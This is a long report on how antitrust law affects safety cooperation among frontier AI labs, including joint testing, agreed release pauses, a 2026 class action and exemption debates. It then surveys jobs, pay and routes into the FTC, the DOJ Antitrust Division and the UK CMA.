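Suppose two labs test each other's models for willingness to help with a cyberattack and exchange the results. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a broadly similar joint evaluation in 2025 on models they had already released. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, weighing the exchange's benefits against its harm to competition. Each lab finds faults that its own testers missed and can sell a more reliable product. But results for an unreleased model could show a rival how good the model is and when it will launch, and the rival might then compete less hard. The labs can reduce that risk by leaving out prices and launch plans, or by sending the results through an outside evaluator.

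Existing statutes also reduce the antitrust risk of collaborating on safety. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. A 2015 statute also exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cybersecurity threats. Felstead suspects that the 2025 exercise may have covered only released models because the companies feared regulators. If so, that fear kept them from including unreleased models, which the law would probably have allowed.

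#### Agreeing to delay more capable models

Now suppose the same labs agree that neither will release a model above a certain capability for six months. This is an agreement to restrict output, which rivals usually do to raise prices. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements under the per se rule, which would prevent the labs from presenting their reasons. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case, however, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. Labs can sell models without agreeing on anything, so the exception probably wouldn't help them much. The research statute also excludes agreements that restrict output.

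Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the labs would still face *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association of engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good, so a defendant could not win by arguing that competition was dangerous in its own industry. The labs would have to show that their delay improved competition.

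Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. That argument is reasonable, but the engineers had a similar one, since people who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The labs would have to distinguish their case by the scale of the danger, which a judge would have to assess with little precedent.

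Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a more careful scheme. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, other developers would pause work on similar models, and all would resume once they met defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to the scheme, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment under section 1 |
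|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Labs exchange safety test results | Rule of reason, and usually defensible |
| Each lab hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Uncertain: one lab's failure still stops another lab's work |
| Labs formally agree to pause together | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| A statute requires every lab to stop at a set threshold | Little risk, because the labs are obeying the law |

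To work, a pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other labs, compliance checks and some penalty for cheating. Each of these is also good evidence of an agreement, so making a pause more effective increases the legal risk.

### The consumer lawsuit

The legal risk became real on September 18, 2026, when four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages and an injunction. The alleged victims include paid subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

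According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their case without leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer. Two days after it appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and the per se rule wouldn't require them to.

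The case has obvious gaps. Several weeks of joint work could have been about test methods rather than a promise to hold back a model. The plaintiffs also have to show that they suffered a loss, and labs that released new models almost weekly in August will not look like a cartel that has halted its work. American law generally protects companies that lobby the government, so asking for a waiver can't by itself be the violation. The plaintiffs instead cite the request as proof that the companies knew coordination was risky.

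Even a weak case can have an effect, because a lab's lawyers now have a real complaint to show any executive who wants to discuss timing with a rival. Other plaintiffs can keep a lab in court for years even if the FTC and DOJ never bring a case, and neither agency can stop them.

### The dispute over an exemption

The labs' best argument for an exemption is that even if officials promise not to sue, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general still can, and only Congress can stop them. A lab might sincerely want to hold back a model but release it anyway because its lawyers won't let it find out whether its rivals would wait. Refusing an exemption that was needed could do much more harm than granting an unnecessary one, which would at worst reduce competition somewhat.

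It is less clear how much the labs have asked for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Mills, the bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) also supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Someone could support an exemption for sharing information but oppose one for a pause.

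The administration's phrase sums up the opposing case, since "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out. A pause preserves the labs' ranking at the time it begins. The leaders keep their customers and can save some of the money they would have spent on the next model, while a challenger that was about to catch up has to stop. The leaders would probably also write the tests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse", but they accept that safety talks should happen and propose a structure for them.

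This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because a sincere executive would still gain from a freeze and outsiders have no good way to tell sincerity from self-interest. It is a weaker argument against having any exemption at all, because Congress could limit one to specific triggers, put a government body in charge of them and set an end date. Felstead, who wants the law to make room for safety agreements, also insists on conditions that would prevent ordinary collusion.

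Many antitrust lawyers want something more modest than a formal exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of experts. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in agency guidance, including business review letters, in which the DOJ says whether it intends to challenge proposed conduct. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for these letters, but opposed a general exemption because industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and said that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't say how many people answered, so the answers are informed opinions but can't be read as a poll. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks labs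 already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

The lawyers are probably right about sharing test results, where the law already tends to favour the labs and a letter from the DOJ might be enough to reassure a nervous general counsel. They are less convincing on an agreed delay. A business review letter describes the DOJ's intentions and doesn't bind a court or a private plaintiff, so it would not have stopped the *Buist* suit. The labs would need Congress either to exempt a binding pause from antitrust law or to require one. Requiring one has the advantage that elected officials would set the terms. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

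### The collaboration guidelines

The obvious place for any official guidance is a replacement for the guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines dated from 2000 and included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. Ferguson dissented from the withdrawal.

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether new guidance would be valuable and what it should contain. Comments were due April 24, according to the law firm Cadwalader. Felstead reports that several respondents wanted protection for safety work between AI labs. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not seem to have published new ones by early December.

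Someone hoping to influence AI policy from inside an agency may have a better opportunity in writing guidance than in working on a high-profile investigation. A few paragraphs explaining which test results rivals may exchange, and through whom, would probably change what labs do within months. The people who draft such guidance are mostly career lawyers and economists, but a later pair of agency heads can quickly withdraw it by a vote, as happened in 2024.

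### Does promoting competition speed up an unsafe race?

Competition officials tend to treat more rivals and faster releases as signs of success, but these alarm people who think labs are already moving too fast to test their models properly. On resigning as a head of safety research at OpenAI in 2024, Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In its charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that keeping this promise might violate section 1.

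On this view, the agencies make matters worse by trying to keep chips and cloud computing open to more developers, which adds competitors to the race, and by forbidding agreements that might let developers slow down. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns of a "race to the bottom on safety" and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating to avoid it.

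The usual reply is that concentration is dangerous too. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that an unregulated AI oligopoly would harm the economy, politics and national security. A government that depends on one lab would find it hard to punish that lab. Rivals also expose problems. Anthropic discovered its April incidents only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review its own records.

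It isn't obvious that having fewer labs would slow them down either, since two are enough for a race. Some economists think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that tends towards one supplier, because training a model is expensive, answering a question is cheap, and more users bring more data. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. If they are wrong, only one lab can win the market, and the labs have even more reason to cut corners until one does.

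So the racing objection is strong against the ban on agreements and fairly weak against merger control. Letting Microsoft or Amazon buy a lab outright would remove an independent company without giving anybody more time to test. A rule that applied to every lab would slow them all, and Narechania and Sitaraman also prefer rules set in advance to antitrust suits brought afterwards. But the FTC and the DOJ can't impose such a rule under competition law. An official who worries mainly about racing would be more comfortable working in consumer protection, where a successful case makes it more expensive to cut corners however many labs there are.

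## What job notices and staffing figures show about skills and entry

Lawyers run most of the FTC's consumer protection cases. According to a January 2026 job notice reposted by FreshGovJobs, they decide whether a matter deserves an investigation, choose the legal theory, investigate, and recommend whether to drop the case, settle it or go to court. The openings were in five divisions, including advertising and privacy, where a case about an AI lab's safety claims would fit naturally.

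Applicants can't count on getting such a case, and the leadership's priorities shape recruitment too. In another 2026 notice, the FTC sought the same kind of lawyer to work on practices affecting children and families, including treatment for gender dysphoria in minors.

### Lawyers and economists

The DOJ job closest to AI policy is in the Antitrust Division's Competition Policy and Advocacy Section in Washington. The lawyers there mostly advise, although the Division's job notice is titled *Trial Attorney*. They counsel the Division's leaders, analyse draft federal and state laws, and help write guidance such as the Merger Guidelines. AI is among the section's listed subjects. A lawyer there might well draft part of the new collaboration guidelines, or comment on a bill to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

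Applicants need a law degree, active bar membership and "substantial familiarity with competition law and policy". They also need at least 18 months of legal experience for the lowest grade on offer and four years for the highest. In September 2026 the FTC sought three lawyers for similar advisory work in its Office of Policy Planning.

The FTC's *GENERAL ATTORNEY (TR) (Antitrust Law Enforcement)* (2026) notice listed a salary of $102,415 to $197,200 in Washington for lawyers who bring antitrust cases. Large American law firms pay new graduates more than the top of that range.

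Economists at all three agencies work out whether a deal or a practice harms competition. An economics adviser at the CMA works on mergers, market investigations and enforcement cases, according to a job notice from about 2024. In its 2025 notice for a senior post, *Director, Economics*, the CMA asks for long casework experience or a record in empirical industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how companies compete. The American agencies usually want a PhD.

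On an AI case, an economist might estimate whether a cloud provider would gain by refusing chips to a lab whose models compete with the provider's. The provider would lose the lab's payments, but some of the lab's customers would switch to the provider's models. The answer depends on how many customers switch and how profitable they are.

Economists at US agencies may also have to defend their estimates in court. Gould (2026), the FTC's acting inspector general, reports in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* that the competition bureau used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025, partly to save money on outside witnesses.

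### Data scientists and technologists

The DOJ Antitrust Division advertised for data scientists in summer 2026. These staff help decide which data to demand from a company and in what format, talk to the company's database specialists, check what arrives and prepare it for the Division's economists. In an AI case, the data might be a cloud provider's records of which customers asked for GPUs and when they got them, which could show whether a partner lab was served before customers who were ahead of it in line.

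Candidates need a quantitative degree or equivalent coursework. They also need a year of relevant experience with tools such as SQL or Python, or three years of doctoral study.

The CMA's equivalent team has about twenty data scientists and engineers, according to its *Lead Data Scientist* notice of November 2025. They analyse evidence for cases, build most of the agency's tools and have some freedom to experiment with large language models. Applicants take a coding test before the interview.

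Technologists explain how a product works and what a company could change about it. The CMA's job notice, *Senior Technology Adviser at Competition Markets Authority* (2025), covers casework, research on AI and algorithmic systems, and reports for colleagues without a technical background. Knowledge of frontier models would probably help more in this job than in any other at the CMA. If the CMA used its power to make Google run a specified test of its systems, a technologist would have to help specify the test. In a blog post, the CMA (2023) described its technologists as "a relatively small team".

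The FTC's technologists work in its Office of Technology, which wrote the study of cloud partnerships. Stephanie Nguyen, the office's first head, said at its founding in 2023 that the agency needed to "staff up" because technology was changing too fast for a case-by-case approach (Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*).

The office has probably become less prominent. It still appears on the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), and the agency's *Bureau Directors* page lists Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer. But the FTC (2026) left the office out when it told the Senate which four components carry out the agency's work. The FTC doesn't seem to have published a current headcount for the office, so outsiders can't tell whether it is as large as it was under Nguyen.

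The FTC does have new technical work to do. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms must remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Gould reports that the FTC expects to spend about $10 million on a secure reporting system, new procedures and trained staff.

### Case and policy officers at the CMA

Case officers plan the work of an investigation, research the market, draft documents and keep the records. On an AI merger inquiry, a junior case officer might track which questions a lab has answered and summarise its replies for the lawyers and economists.

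Recruits to the CMA's *Case Officer Graduate Scheme* spend a year in each of three teams. They need only a lower second-class degree (a 2:2) in any subject, which makes this the most accessible of the professional jobs described here. After three years, they can apply for promotion to Grade 7, the level where many of the CMA's specialists work.

Policy officers advise the rest of government. In its February 2026 notice for a *Principal Economic Policy Adviser*, the CMA asks for a strong grounding in economics, from either study or work, and an understanding of how policy and legislation are made. If ministers proposed licences for frontier models, this adviser might write the CMA's assessment of how the licences would affect smaller developers.

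| Job | Agency | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust lawyer | FTC, 2026 | $102,415 to $197,200 |
| Data scientist | DOJ Antitrust Division, 2026 | Grade GS-11, which starts at $85,447 in Washington |
| Director of economics | CMA, 2025 | £104,365 to £111,100 |
| Economics adviser | CMA, about 2024 | £59,100 to £66,750 |
| Economic policy adviser | CMA, 2026 | £63,800 to £71,550 |
| Lead data scientist | CMA, 2025 | From £61,575 |
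| Senior technology adviser | CMA, 2025 | From £59,100 |
| Graduate case officer | CMA, 2026 | £39,500, then from £61,300 at Grade 7 |

The CMA also has offices in Belfast, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh and Manchester, so many of its staff can avoid London rents. It normally starts newcomers to the civil service at the bottom of the pay band.

### Useful skills that few notices require

AI cases call for skills that the formal requirements barely mention. One is reading investment and cloud contracts, where the terms that give a cloud provider influence may be in an attached schedule and easy to miss. A lawyer who has negotiated such contracts will know which schedule to check.

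It also helps to know how labs train models and how they serve them, meaning run finished models for customers. Training a large model uses thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months, while a lab can spread customers' requests across several data centres and sometimes across different makes of chip. A lab might therefore find it fairly easy to move its customer traffic to another cloud provider but very hard to move its training. Staff who don't know the difference may accept a company's claim that switching cloud providers is easy or impossible.

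The same knowledge helps staff write better information demands. Suppose the FTC asks a lab for "all safety reports" on a model. The lab could hand over a few polished PDFs and leave out the raw test logs, the chat threads in which engineers argued about the results, and the tests of earlier versions. A good demand lists these records and specifies the dates it covers. It also has to be narrow enough to survive a challenge and to spare staff from reviewing millions of irrelevant files.

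Even a narrow demand for documents can produce a huge number of them. Staff sort them with search tools and, increasingly, AI, but someone still has to notice when two executives describe the same incident differently. Staff then have to explain the findings to a judge or minister who has never trained a model. Most of the notices ask for clear writing, which is the easiest of these skills to demonstrate before applying.

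### Ways in

New law graduates have traditionally joined the DOJ through the Attorney General's Honors Program. An offer doesn't guarantee a job, since the department withdrew offers in January 2025.

The CMA's graduate scheme has been steadier, but it is small. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* counts 26 people on the three-year scheme, which suggests an intake of about nine a year. In 2026 candidates had to complete four online tests and a written application by 5 May. Those who passed went on to an assessment centre in June and an interview in July. The CMA warned that it might raise the pass mark if many people applied, but did not say how many it expected. Without applicant numbers, nobody can work out the odds of getting onto this scheme or into the other jobs described here.

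Internships are another way to start. The CMA's *Economics Intern* notice of December 2024 offered up to a year's work at £25,300 to £26,600. Its *Business and Financial Intern* notice of July 2026 describes work on live projects. In the United States, people without a law degree can apply for paralegal jobs. The FTC's *Lead Paralegal Specialist* (2026) notice offered $85,447 to $111,087, the same pay range as for a GS-11 data scientist in Washington. Gould reports that the FTC has been concentrating on paralegals because they strengthen its litigation teams at lower cost.

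Technical applicants to the DOJ's Antitrust Division may benefit from direct hiring, which skips the usual ranking of candidates and the preference for veterans. The Division sends every qualified applicant to the hiring official and expects to choose within 30 to 60 days of the closing date. It also rejects any résumé longer than two pages, which probably disqualifies a fair number of academics.

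Established lawyers and economists can join the CMA on secondment. Almost 60 lawyers from more than 20 firms had taken part in its secondment programme when it advertised places starting in April 2025, and there is a similar programme for competition economists (the CMA's *Calling all graduates* page has notices of both). Secondees can try the work without giving up their jobs, though the CMA would presumably keep them away from cases involving their firms' clients.

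Academics can occasionally enter through fellowships. UKRI (2025), the UK's public research funder, offered an economics researcher a year at the CMA from February 2026, with three part-time months on either side. The fellowship covered competition and economic growth, so a fellow interested in AI would have had to connect the subject to AI themselves.

### Nationality, shares and later jobs

The DOJ's notices are open only to US citizens, and the FTC's antitrust notice is nearly as strict. The CMA accepts British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and many Europeans with settled or pre-settled status there. Americans generally can't apply to the CMA, even with a visa that would make a Canadian or an Indian eligible.

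Officials who own shares in AI companies can be kept off the most interesting cases. In the United States, it is a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, and a spouse's shares count too. A standard exemption has long allowed officials to hold up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares of a company directly involved in a case, but it does not cover shares in a private company. A former AI lab employee who kept much equity would have to sell it or stay off that lab's cases, and perhaps off cases against its closest rivals.

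CMA staff must declare outside interests that could cause a conflict. The agency then decides how to manage the risk.

American officials who start job talks with a lab must stop working on matters that affect it. After leaving, they can never represent anyone before the government in a specific matter on which they did substantial work. FTC rules also restrict behind-the-scenes help. A lawyer who had worked on the FTC's investigation of frontier labs could join Anthropic or OpenAI, but could not help defend the company in that investigation.

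The CMA reviews many new jobs before staff can take them. All senior civil servants, and the competition specialists in the two grades below, must fill in a form before joining a new employer. Anyone going to a company with strategic market status, such as Google, will almost certainly have to fill one in too. According to the CMA's annual report, 90 people leaving the civil service applied in 2025–26, and the agency set conditions for 29 of them and found none of the new jobs unsuitable. Senior civil servants received conditions more often, with 13 of 14 receiving them, compared with 16 of the 58 people in the next two grades.

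### Where people go next

Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, rose through political appointments. He held senior posts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in Trump's first term and was later chief of staff to Commissioner Holyoak, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Names General Counsel and Heads of Consumer Protection and Competition Bureaus*. A career like this can lead to authority over AI cases, but it depends on which party wins elections.

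Sarah Cardell's career had less to do with party politics. Cardell was a partner at the law firm Slaughter and May, moved to the energy regulator Ofgem, and became the CMA's general counsel in 2013 and its chief executive nine years later. Stephanie Nguyen, the technologist, left the FTC for a research fellowship at Georgetown University. None of the three went to a frontier lab.

These people reached top positions, and their employers had reason to publicise their careers. Someone who spent six years reviewing supermarket mergers and then joined a law firm would leave much less of a public record. These careers therefore show which paths exist, but not how common those paths are or how much influence these people had when they were junior.

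According to the law firm Steptoe, many people leaving the US federal agencies go into private practice, but a significant number join state attorneys general. A state official told the firm's readers that some states have doubled or tripled their antitrust resources in three years. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, so a lawyer who leaves Washington for a state office does not have to give up AI work.

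In its guide *AI policy in the US government*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step because it usually takes so long to become senior. It also argues that even fairly junior people can make a big difference, since decision makers often defer to experts.

A junior technologist at an antitrust agency who knows what a lab's test logs look like might add the question that uncovers an incident, but has no power to open the investigation. Job notices don't help much in judging how much influence such a person has, since agencies write them to attract applicants.

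### Do the departures help newcomers?

Steptoe reports from official data that roughly one in five lawyers who worked for the US federal government at the end of 2024 had left by March 2026. That figure covers every agency and includes people who would have retired or moved on anyway. Steptoe also relays rougher estimates that the Antitrust Division lost at least 86 lawyers and economists and the FTC lost about 60 attorneys. Neither estimate includes a starting total, so we can't calculate departure rates from them.

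Gould's figure for the FTC is much higher because it covers all employees, about 250 of whom left in the 2025 fiscal year. That was nearly double the usual number and more than the roughly 175 people the agency had added during its earlier expansion.

The CMA has also shrunk, from 1,157 people on its payroll in December 2024 (CMA, 2025) to 992 in March 2026 (CMA, 2026), a fall of 14%. It reported 977 in July (CMA, 2026). These totals include new hires and staff in all professions, so they aren't directly comparable with the American figure for lawyers. Much of the fall was planned, and 73 people left through a voluntary exit scheme in 2025–26.

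The CMA's junior grades shrank the most. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the number of staff below Grade 7 fell by about 24%, while the number at Grade 7 and above fell by about 10%. The July count may not include an autumn intake of graduates, but an intake of about nine would make little difference to this comparison.

There is some evidence that the departures have made it easier to get hired at the US agencies. The FTC hired three attorneys between January and September 2025, but by February 2026 it was bringing in 15 more, plus 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division were both recruiting lawyers for merger work in June. Before leaving, the division's chief said that applicants no longer needed the substantial profile it once required, and presented this as good news for young attorneys (Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC,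 DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*).

But newcomers also need people to learn from. A new lawyer learns to draft a demand for documents largely by having an experienced colleague correct the first few. In June, acting chiefs ran 10 of the Division's 11 sections, and three of the FTC's four merger units had acting heads. In 2020 the FTC's *Careers in the Bureau of Competition* page promised mentors and training in depositions, negotiation and trial work. These would be harder to provide after so many departures. Steptoe also suggests that short-staffed agencies may settle more cases and have little time for anything beyond merger reviews, which would leave new recruits with fewer trials and fewer investigations of how AI companies behave.

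The openings may not last, either. The FTC's budget for 2026 fell by about 10%, to $383.6 million, though it has asked for $426.7 million for 2027. A House subcommittee has backed a record $313 million for the DOJ's Antitrust Division, but at the end of November the division's *Antitrust Division Employment* page listed only one opening, for a physical security specialist, and none for lawyers, economists or law students.

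The departures probably help lawyers and economists with a few years' experience more than they help new graduates. Someone who knows how to run a case can fill a vacant post with less supervision. A graduate may get responsibility sooner but will have fewer people to ask for help. At the CMA, where junior posts have shrunk most, experienced applicants can also aim for a larger share of the remaining jobs.
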